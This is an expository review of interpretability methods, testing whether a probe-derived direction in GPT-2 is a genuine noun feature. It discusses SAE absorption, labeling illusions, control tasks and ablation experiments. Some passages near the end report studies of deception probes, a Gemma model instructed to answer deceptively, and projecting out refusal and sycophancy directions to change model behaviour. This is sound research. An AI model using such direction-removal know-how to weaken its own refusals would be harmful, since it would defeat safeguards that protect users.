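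If GPT-2 did have a noun feature, an SAE might still have no latent for it. Training penalises every activation, so a latent that is active on a quarter of all tokens adds a lot to the penalty. The penalty alone wouldn't prevent a noun latent, since dense latents exist. But every noun is also a particular word, and the dictionary has room for latents that respond to particular words or groups of words. Together, those latents can represent the noun feature without a separate noun latent.

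An SAE can lack a single noun latent because of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. If "noun" split into ten latents that each covered a tenth of all nouns, each would have an F1 of only 0.18 as a noun detector, even with perfect precision. Researchers would label the ten "animals", "places" and so on, and report that the SAE has no noun latent.

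Feature absorption is a worse problem than splitting, which leaves latents with accurate labels. In absorption, a broad latent doesn't activate on some of the tokens it should respond to, because narrower latents now contain part of its direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by studying first letters, where the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, trained a probe for each letter, and looked for the SAE latent closest to each probe.

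In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to be a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 of 0.81. But it didn't activate on the word "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

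The researchers then set individual latents to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its scores for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" therefore contained the information that the word starts with S.

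The same can happen to nouns, and Chanin and colleagues prove why it lowers the training loss. To apply their argument, let n be a noun direction and h a perpendicular direction for the word "house", so that the activation for "house" is n + h. The SAE has a noun latent and a "house" latent, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The noun latent's activity is (n − δh)·x, or zero if that is negative, and its dictionary direction is n.
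- The "house" latent's activity is h·x, or zero if that is negative, and its dictionary direction is h + δn.

On "house", the noun latent has an activity of 1 − δ and the "house" latent has an activity of 1. The rebuilt activation is

(1 − δ)n + (h + δn) = n + h,

which is exactly right for every δ. The penalty, meanwhile, is the sum of the two activities, 2 − δ. It is lowest at δ = 1, when the noun latent is silent on "house". Many SAEs fix the length of dictionary directions at 1, in which case the "house" latent needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild the activation alone. This is still less than 2.

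Suppose 250 of 1,000 tokens are nouns, and 150 of those are words common enough to have their own latents. With full absorption, the noun latent is active only on the other 100, so its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is at most 0.57. It would look like a latent for uncommon nouns. If every noun had its own latent, the noun latent would never be active, even though the network's noun direction would be unchanged.

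Words that are only sometimes nouns complicate this. "Drink" can be a verb, so a "drink" latent that always added n would be wrong in "I drink water". Chanin and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a narrow feature occurred with the broad one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the broad latent stayed on, but with an activity of 0.67 instead of 1. A noun latent might therefore be more likely to stay on for ambiguous words than for words that are always nouns.

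Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports highest average rates of about 0.35, meaning absorption accounted for about 35% of the tokens the probe got right. The measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the broad latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. But these rates are for first letters, and nobody appears to have measured the rate for nouns.

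Theory doesn't settle what a particular SAE will do, either, because training doesn't necessarily reach the solution with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with nested features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features or merged them in the predicted way.

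There are ways to look for a noun direction despite absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces both splitting and absorption by penalising latents with similar directions for being active together, so an SAE trained this way might reveal a noun latent that ordinary ones hide. Averaging the dictionary directions of many noun words takes less compute. If 100 such latents had each fully absorbed n, and their remaining parts were of length one and perpendicular to n and to one another, the average would be only about 6 degrees from n. But it would also contain anything else those words have in common.

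### How an SAE can show a feature the network doesn't use

The opposite mistake can also happen, as in the earlier thought experiment about elephants, which the post credits to Bushnaq. The arithmetic is similar to that for absorption. Rebuilding an elephant from perpendicular directions for "gray", "animal" and "large" takes three latents with an activity of 1 each, for a penalty of 3. A single latent pointing along their sum needs an activity of √3, for a penalty of about 1.73. If elephants are common enough in the text, the lower penalty can justify including an elephant latent in the dictionary.

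Steering with the elephant latent would probably also work, because adding it adds all three properties the network does use. The output might well become about elephants even if no part of the network treats "elephant" as a unit. A noun latent could be a similar bundle of properties, such as "names a thing" and "can follow a determiner".

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods that break up one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, meaning patterns that explain their statistics, rather than the features that the model's computations use. The same objection applies to a linear probe, which also works on one layer's activations. The flow was supposed to avoid this problem by bringing in the layer's response.

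An experiment on untrained networks shows that a sensible-looking latent proves little. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on the same models with random weights. They scored each SAE on how well it rebuilt activations and on auto-interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and researchers check how well the description predicts where the latent is active. The scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings.

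A random network hasn't learned anything about language, but its activations still depend on which tokens it receives. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "house" in a random network just because the word recurs. A general noun latent would be harder to explain this way, because random weights give "house" and "democracy" nothing in common. So the result casts more doubt on single-word latents than it would on a general noun latent, if one were found. Running the part-of-speech analysis on a random network would show how much of the grouping comes from the words alone.

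SAEs do pick up some of what training adds. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how the latents after an MLP layer depend on the latents before it. Even with ordinary SAEs, each latent depended on somewhat fewer earlier latents in trained networks than in random ones. So latents are somewhat better aligned with a trained network's computation than expected by chance, but this is an average over many latents and doesn't show that any particular latent is.

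### What would a flowed noun probe do?

Neither finding a noun latent nor failing to find one would settle whether the network has a noun feature, so how the network treats nouns remains an open question. There are at least four possibilities, and the gradient flow should give different results depending on which is true.

The network might have **one noun direction**. If that direction is also an amplification maximum, accurate noun probes trained on different texts should usually end there, as long as they start in its basin. The end point should respond to "bicycle", "justice" and "London" alike and still detect nouns well, so a label as narrow as "abstract nouns" would be surprising. If the direction isn't a maximum, we can learn little about it from the end point.

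The network might instead have several noun-type directions, such as one for concrete nouns (c) and one for abstract nouns (a). Suppose 60% of the training nouns are concrete, 40% are abstract, and the two directions are perpendicular. The difference of means is then 0.6c + 0.4a, which is 34 degrees from c and 56 degrees from a. With two equal gates, gradient flow starting from the difference of means ends at c.

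But if the layer's gate for abstract nouns is three times as strong, the border between the basins is only about 26 degrees from c, as in the earlier two-gate example. The same flow then ends at a, even though most of the training nouns were concrete. That end point would be a real feature, but it would miss 60% of the nouns the original probe could detect. Probes trained on news and on philosophy might also end at different maxima. This possibility fits the label "abstract nouns" well.

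A third possibility is that nouns occupy a subspace of two or more dimensions, with no single direction for "noun". Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a similar problem for curved structures, which no single latent can capture but a group of latents can cover together. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may cover the right space without aligning with the model's directions in it.

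If the layer amplified every direction in a plane equally, the maxima would form a circle, and different noun probes would stop at different points on it. *In search of natural features* reports essentially no such continuous families of maxima, only separate points. This is evidence against a noun plane that the layer amplifies evenly. If the layer amplified the plane unevenly, the plane could still have a few separate maxima, and the flow would find one of them and miss the rest of the plane.

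Finally, the probe might end at a direction for **a broader class that overlaps with nouns**, such as content words. Verb and adjective probes should then often end at the same maximum, which should respond to "run" and "green" as well as "house". A moderately good F1 score on nouns wouldn't rule this out, because a perfect content-word detector would still score 0.67 if half of all content words were nouns. An experimenter would need to check content words that aren't nouns.

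The results so far fit separate directions for several noun types, or a direction for a broader class, somewhat better than a single noun direction. The label for the maximum the probe flowed to is narrower than "noun", and many of Gemma's dense latents are broader. But this evidence comes from one flowed probe in GPT-2 and from SAEs for other models, and those SAEs could easily have missed a single noun direction because of absorption.

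The network could also use more than one of these at once. One part might read a general noun direction to predict a verb, while another reads a direction for place names to retrieve a fact about Paris. Both could be features even if no single dictionary contains them both, as Bushnaq's objection to treating activations as sums of features implies. The flow can return only one direction for each starting point, so it would make this network look as if it had a single noun feature.

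## How far can top-scoring tokens and steered text support a label?

The label "abstract nouns" is based on the tokens with the largest components along the maximum and on the text GPT-2 produced when steered with it. Researchers label most directions this way because both kinds of evidence are quick to gather. Here the evidence makes it fairly likely that the direction is related to nouns, but it doesn't show whether the direction responds to most nouns or whether "abstract" belongs in the label.

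### How researchers collect top-scoring examples

Researchers find the top examples for a direction by running the network over a large body of text, recording each token's component along the direction, and sorting the results. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such examples for SAE latents, uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens of web text, for one set of GPT-2 small latents. A person or a language model then looks for what the top examples have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site's automatic labels come from only the five highest-scoring sentences.

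The top of such a list is a tiny and unusual sample. If components follow a bell curve, the top 20 of 3.1 million tokens are more than four standard deviations above the mean. The amplification score depends on far more tokens. The post doesn't give its threshold, but if it were one standard deviation above the mean, about 500,000 tokens would pass, and the top 20 would be 0.004% of them. The top tokens could therefore be a poor guide to the ones that gave the maximum its high score.

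### One direction with several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether top examples suggest the same label on different texts. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and its activations have 768 dimensions, like those of GPT-2 small. The researchers took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by one vector from BERT's final layer, then ranked the sentences along single neurons (the coordinate axes of the space) and along random directions.

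The top sentences for neuron 221 had a different theme in each source, so anyone who looked at only one source could have labeled the neuron confidently. On Quora, the sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described events on a particular date, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a coat or a briefcase.

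Pairs of annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

The result for random directions is the most worrying for the noun experiment, because a direction can have a clear pattern in its top examples even if it has no special role in the network.

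Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each source occupies its own region of activation space, so different kinds of sentence lie furthest along a direction in each. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the few furthest along any direction often share a topic. Finally, people differ a lot in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

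Some directions did keep their meaning across sources. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as sentences scored higher on a neuron. This was true of 23–30% of word–neuron pairs within a single source and only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The top tokens for the abstract-noun direction's neighbour include God, Buddhism, bicycles and bananas. God and Buddhism could easily appear together just because religious words lie close to one another in activation space. Bicycles and bananas are harder to explain this way, because they have little to do with religion or with each other. The most obvious thing these words share is that they are all nouns, which is some evidence for a grammatical label over a topical one. Ranking tokens from news, fiction and technical manuals separately would test this.

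The BERT study used vectors for whole sentences, whereas the noun experiment used vectors for single tokens, so the illusion may be weaker or stronger in GPT-2. Heap and colleagues later found that SAE latents from random networks often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones, which is also a reason for caution about labels. Researchers have since changed how they choose examples. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 examples per latent, five from each of four bands of activation strength. These examples better represent how the latent behaves on one body of text, but the label could still change on another.

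### Inputs built by optimisation

One can also construct a high-scoring input instead of searching for one in existing text. *ContextBench* (2025) traces this idea to work on image models by Mordvintsev and colleagues in 2015 and Olah and colleagues in 2017, who used gradients to create images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. This method, gradient ascent on the input, can start from random noise. It computes how each pixel affects the neuron, changes all the pixels slightly to increase the neuron's activation, and repeats. The noun probe's flow instead keeps the text fixed and changes the probe's direction.

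Text is harder to optimise than an image because you can't adjust a token in small steps, as you can a pixel's brightness. Trying every combination is also impractical, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of just five tokens.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapts a method from research on adversarial attacks that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. The adapted method searches for the best trade-offs between high activation and fluent text. Searching for high activation alone tends to produce token strings that are hard to interpret. The method works for arbitrary directions in activation space, so one could use it on the abstract-noun maximum.

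Optimised prompts can show how the direction responds to text that a corpus doesn't contain. If the best prompts for the maximum were strings of punctuation, the label "abstract nouns" would look doubtful. But optimised prompts are even more extreme examples than the top tokens in a corpus, so they don't show what the direction does on ordinary tokens.

### What happens below the top

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top examples. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard test set of 50,000.

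| Images, ranked by the neuron's activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images mattered about nine times as much as the average image, but they are so few that they accounted for almost none of the total. Lower activations can also have a different meaning. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on the top images would have left out the animals.

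These figures don't carry over directly to SAE latents. A latent is already zero on most tokens, so the effect of zeroing it is concentrated on fewer inputs. The abstract-noun direction is more like a ResNet neuron, because almost every token has some component along it. The direction could have a second role at moderate values that never appears in its top tokens.

### Precision and recall

Whether the direction responds only to nouns (precision) and whether it responds to most nouns (recall) are separate questions about the label. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 tokens, where "active" means that the component along the direction is above some threshold.

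| Tokens (invented counts) | Active | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Other nouns | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Everything else | 15 | 735 | 750 |

The label "noun" has a precision of 80% (60 of 75 active tokens) but a recall of only 24% (60 of 250 nouns). "Abstract noun" has lower precision (64%) but higher recall (69%). Its F1 score is 0.66, compared with 0.37 for "noun".

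A list of top tokens shows only a label's precision, and only at the highest activations. If the top 20 tokens in this example were all abstract nouns, the labels "abstract noun", "noun" and "content word" would all look perfect, because widening a label can never lower its precision.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, followed up the image work by testing 18 ways of scoring a label. They made correct labels too broad by adding each one to random inputs until twice as many inputs had it, which should lower a good score. F1 fell for 99.8% of neurons, but the share of top-scoring inputs that fit the label never fell. They call this share recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. In their theoretical analysis, recall was the only score that failed this test for concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, as nouns are. Mixing top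 examples with random ones is a common compromise, but with this sampling the correlation between label and activation fell for only 60% of neurons.

Bicycles and bananas are concrete, so "noun" may fit the real direction better than "abstract noun". But the post doesn't report recall for either label, so the direction could fail to detect most nouns.

Noun labels are unusually easy to check because researchers already have text with the nouns marked. For most labels, a person or a language model has to judge which tokens fit. Kim and colleagues warn that the same kind of model often writes the label and then grades it, so the grading can miss errors in the label.

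The type of test matters too. In one test that Kim and colleagues use, a language model reads whole passages and decides from the label which ones activate the latent. This test would be useless for a noun label because nearly every passage contains nouns. In another of their tests, the model judges whether marks on individual tokens are in the right places, which would suit a noun label much better.

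### Does the direction respond to new examples?

Recall is hard to measure when nobody is sure of the right label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a label. A language model is given 15 passages that activate an SAE latent, but no description of the latent, and is asked to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

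They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they looked easy to label from their examples but failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million.

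Poorly written test texts don't seem to explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples mixed in with them.

A failure rate of 6% is fairly reassuring, although Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents they sampled from this SAE, mostly because those latents were too rare or didn't activate on shortened passages. One could run the same test on the abstract-noun direction after choosing a threshold. But high sensitivity wouldn't show that the direction is a general noun feature. If the 15 examples were all abstract nouns, the new texts would be built around abstract nouns too, so the test would never include "house" or "dog".

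### Searching for the label by gradient descent

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, keep the direction and the text fixed and optimise the label. They ask a language model, Llama 3 8B, whether a given word in a sentence is an example of some concept. The name of the concept starts as a blend of many tokens. If p is the list of their probabilities and E is the table of token vectors, the model receives the blend E·p in place of a word. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities to minimise

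loss = prediction error + λ₁ × entropy of p + λ₂ × unnaturalness.

The first term is small when the model's answers match where the feature is active. The entropy term favours putting all the probability on one token, and the last term penalises tokens to which the model gives low probability at that place in the prompt.

The search settled on "animal" for an animal feature after about 500 steps and on "mamm" for a mammal feature after about 300. It also found suitable labels for numbers and Chinese text.

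The mammal feature was first labelled "animal", because the training text contained few animals that weren't mammals and the broader label fit almost as well. A palindrome feature was labelled "a", because Llama couldn't recognise palindromes even when given the right label. These features were artificial and either on or off, and the researchers adjusted the settings for each.

The mammal failure is the same mistake as labeling a direction "noun" when it responds only to abstract nouns. That mistake should be less likely here, because ordinary text contains many concrete nouns that would count against the broader label. However, the method can return only single tokens, so it could return "noun" but not "abstract noun".

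### What steered text adds

Steered text shows what a direction does to the output, which can differ from what activates it. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that activates on phrases about bidding and competition but promotes the word "war". Together, its activating inputs and its effect on the output suggest phrases such as "bidding war".

They tested two ways of describing a latent by its effects. Vocabulary projection multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 and similar models use to turn a final activation into token predictions, then lists the tokens that score highest and lowest. The other method raises the latent's activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose predictions change most. A language model turns each list into a description.

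Two tests then checked each description. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. In the output test, a language model was given text steered with the latent and text steered with each of two random latents, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the pass rates for latents from residual-stream SAEs.

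| Model and source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, top examples | 57% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B, vocabulary projection | 50% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all three descriptions joined | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-2 small, top examples | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-2 small, vocabulary projection | 19% | 44% |
| GPT-2 small, all three descriptions joined | 39% | 46% |

In Gemma, descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, and combining the descriptions did better still. In GPT-2 small, no method worked well. For latents from its MLP layers, descriptions from top examples passed the output test 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the model's small size and weaker performance may make its results noisier. This casts doubt on the noun experiment, which used the same model and relied on a person reading steered text.

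It's also unclear what steering with a noun feature should produce. If later layers use the direction as a sign that the current token is a noun, adding it should make GPT-2 more likely to predict words that often follow nouns, such as "of" and "is". Text full of nouns would better fit a direction that means "a noun comes next". A simpler explanation is also possible, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and final activations into predictions. A direction that resembles the starting vectors of certain words could therefore make those words more likely without any later layer using it.

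The samples offer little support for the label. The post quotes five continuations for the abstract-noun maximum and describes them as "mildly cherrypicked" from 24. "Violence", "joy" and "expertise" appear, but most of the nouns are concrete or name people and places, such as "father", "playground" and "restaurant". "The" occurs 21 times in about 250 words, or 8%, which is slightly more than in ordinary written English. That is surprising for text steered almost directly away from the "the" maximum. Perhaps the steering was weak, or the effects of the two directions are less opposed than the directions themselves.

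Even mild selection matters with so few samples. If a fifth of GPT-2's unsteered continuations would strike a reader as rich in abstract nouns, a batch of 24 unsteered continuations would contain at least five of them 54% of the time. The post doesn't report an unsteered comparison. Counting the abstract nouns in all 24 steered continuations, and in 24 unsteered ones from the same prompts, would be much better evidence than the five continuations the post quotes.

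## What would show that a direction is a noun feature?

The simplest tests check whether a probe learned anything about nouns beyond a list of words. The most demanding tests change the network's activations and measure the effect on its predictions. Apart from some steered text, the LessWrong post reports neither kind of test for its noun probe, so most of the evidence needed to call the direction a "noun feature" is still missing.

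### Could the probe have memorised the words?

A probe could score well by learning a label for each common word, without detecting anything about grammar, since words like "house" are nearly always nouns and words like "because" never are. Even a linear probe has enough capacity for this. With 768 weights, it can usually fit random yes-or-no labels on up to about 1,500 fixed vectors, and the 1,500 most common words make up most of ordinary English text.

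*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for memorisation. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label. "House", for example, might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of a second probe of the same kind trained on the random labels.

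They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer was barely more accurate than the linear one, but it could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorised a good deal too. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, possibly because words are easier to identify from it. Restricting the linear probe to a 10-dimensional subspace raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

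High selectivity rules out memorised words as the main explanation, but the probe could still be using another shortcut. For example, the trace of a preceding determiner helps to predict nouns but doesn't help to learn random word labels, so a probe that used it would easily have high selectivity.

Later work has adapted the control to rule out specific shortcuts. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study of reasoning probes, activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do fairly well by using position alone. In one control, they shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that used only position would score equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen.

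The same method would work for nouns. One could shuffle the noun labels among tokens that follow a determiner, and separately among all other tokens. A probe that detects only the determiner trace would then have a selectivity of zero.

Shuffling all the labels freely is a weaker control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes on 13 models, and average accuracy on a three-way task fell to 33.2%, compared with 69–91% for the real labels. This shows that the probes had learned something that carries over to new examples. But a probe that memorises words would pass too, because free shuffling can give the same word different labels in different places. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a lexical control, a classifier trained on short strings of characters from the text, without activations. Such a classifier would probably do well on nouns, thanks to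 endings such as "-tion", and would show how much of the probe's accuracy requires GPT-2.

Control tasks also have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the control leaves out the cases where context matters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned the random labels with 74.5% accuracy, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for random labels. Activations contain the word's identity, which is all a control task requires.

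Ambiguous words are a more direct test for nouns. A memorised label for "run" can't separate "her morning run" from "they will run".

### What is the probe's score made of?

An SAE can break a probe's score into parts. Since the SAE rebuilds an activation as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the probe's output is approximately

w·x ≈ w·b + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Each latent contributes its activity fᵢ times its dot product with the probe. Multiplying that dot product by the difference between the latent's average activity on nouns and on other tokens shows how much the latent contributes to separating them. The table gives this product for three latents, with invented numbers.

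| Latent | Dot product with probe | Average activity on nouns | Average activity on other tokens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place names | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The word "the" | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Follows a determiner | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The place-name latent is most closely aligned with the probe's direction, but the determiner latent contributes most to separating the classes. A contribution like the one in the second row could lead a flow to the abstract-noun maximum only because the probe gives "the" a low score.

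Decompositions of real probes have found similar components. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for sparse features that predict a probe's score on individual prompts. For a sentiment probe trained on film reviews, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative ones. It seemed to detect that the text was a film review. An important feature for their truthfulness probe responded to place names, probably because the training data included false statements about where cities are.

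One problem with decompositions is that two probes with similar accuracy can decompose into different latents. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for truth with different penalties on large weights, and all of them had training accuracy between 98% and 100%. But when they combined the top 30 latents of the most heavily penalised probe with the top 30 of the unpenalised one, only 7% of the latents in the combined list were in both. They concluded that "the features the probe relies on" wasn't well defined for logistic regression, and used another kind of probe for their main experiments.

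The SAE also leaves part of the activation unexplained, and because of absorption, a probe that reads exactly the network's noun direction could decompose into a list of features for individual common nouns. So a decomposition is better for finding a suspicious component than for showing that a probe reads a single noun feature.

A probe's ingredients can also be principal components. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on reports about insider trading, where its AUC was 0.71. Using only about 15 components, chosen with labelled examples of the new task, raised the AUC to 0.93. The components that the original probe weighted most transferred no better than the full activations, and those with the most variance also did much worse than the chosen ones. Researchers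 should therefore test a noun probe on text from a different source before interpreting its largest ingredients.

### Does changing the direction change the output?

None of these tests shows that the network uses the direction. A first indication that it does is that small changes along the direction would affect how well the network predicts the next token. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured this for several kinds of linguistic information, including part of speech, in two Pythia models. They measured how much of the squared length of the prediction loss's gradient with respect to each activation lies in the subspace that a part-of-speech probe reads. A random 15-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space would capture about 1.5%. They compared the probe's share with this baseline, then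 subtracted the same comparison for a control-task probe.

Wang and colleagues found a positive result for part of speech at every layer and checkpoint they measured from the 64th training step onwards. The loss is therefore more sensitive to these directions than memorised word labels would explain. But they warn against citing this as evidence that a model uses a concept, and their subspace covers all parts of speech, not just nouns.

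Researchers test directly whether a model uses a direction by changing the model's activations. Tiwari and colleagues did this with a probe for whether a factual statement is true, in a version of Gemma 2 9B instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked an SAE's 16,384 latents by their dot product with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in their activity affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 in each ranking had 12 latents in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

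They then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Latents removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score, taking activity into account | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest dot product with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest effect on the output for small changes | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model used something along it. The latents most closely aligned with the direction accounted for only about a third of the effect. In one breakdown, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", which suggests that the removal took away evidence of truth rather than disrupting the model's answers in general. The comparison is less clear-cut on statements not used to choose the latents, where removing latents high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers,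 against 8.5% for latents high only in the probe's ranking.

Palit and colleagues found a much sharper separation. For each prompt, they traced which sparse features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. They then removed the features found only through the probe, only through the output, or through both. The table gives the share of prompts on which Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token changed.

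| Concept | Found only through the probe | Found only through the output | Found through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 25% | 100% | 67% |

Removing the probe-only features for toxicity lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but changed none of the predicted tokens. The probes were differences of class means, so the tilt that logistic regression introduces can't explain the result.

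The second column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose those features because they helped produce the predicted token, and removed around 300 to 540 of them at once. Their tables don't include a comparison with random features. They also used only 50 prompts per concept, and the next word after a toxic sentence doesn't have to depend on its toxicity. This experiment shows that a probe's score can change a lot without affecting one particular prediction, but the model might still use toxicity elsewhere.

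Steering with a direction doesn't show whether the model uses it either. In experiments posted on LessWrong in 2026, an independent researcher compared using a direction v to detect a behaviour, to steer it by adding or subtracting v, and to remove it by projecting v out, which replaces x with x − (v·x)v. The behaviours were refusal and sycophancy in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. For each of four combinations of model and behaviour, the researcher tried a difference of means direction and a logistic regression direction. All eight directions could steer the behaviour and seven detected it well, but only four reliably reduced it when projected out.

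In Gemma, projecting out the difference of means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The researcher then removed the main source of variation within each class and computed the direction again. Projecting out the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, so the first was probably mostly something correlated with refusal. Steering had not revealed this, because a large enough push along a mixed direction can change behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

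### Removing a direction can leave the information behind

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that projecting out a single direction can't show whether a network needs the information. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). This changes the output if later layers read the first number, but not if they read the second. In both cases, a newly trained probe can still recover y.

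Jiang tested this on small networks that track the parity of a string of bits, the nesting depth of brackets or a sequence of permutations. After one projection, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Yet the projection reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third on the bracket task, while the networks' accuracy fell by less than 5% on the other two tasks.

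Jiang then kept training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beat chance or the budget ran out. For parity and permutations, removing all these directions together destroyed 78–98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten settings, so the information that had looked unimportant was essential. Removing random subspaces of the same size destroyed at most 4%. But the procedure is hard to complete in larger models. In pretrained models with 768 dimensions, the same width as GPT-2 small, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance after removing 256 directions.

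For a yes-or-no property such as "noun", a much shorter method is to project out the difference of means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. This makes the average activation the same for nouns and other tokens in one step, after which logistic regression can't do better than ignoring the activation. Projecting out the probe's own direction leaves part of the difference behind, because that direction is tilted away from δ. In Jiang's example, δ points along (1, 1), and removing it erases both copies.

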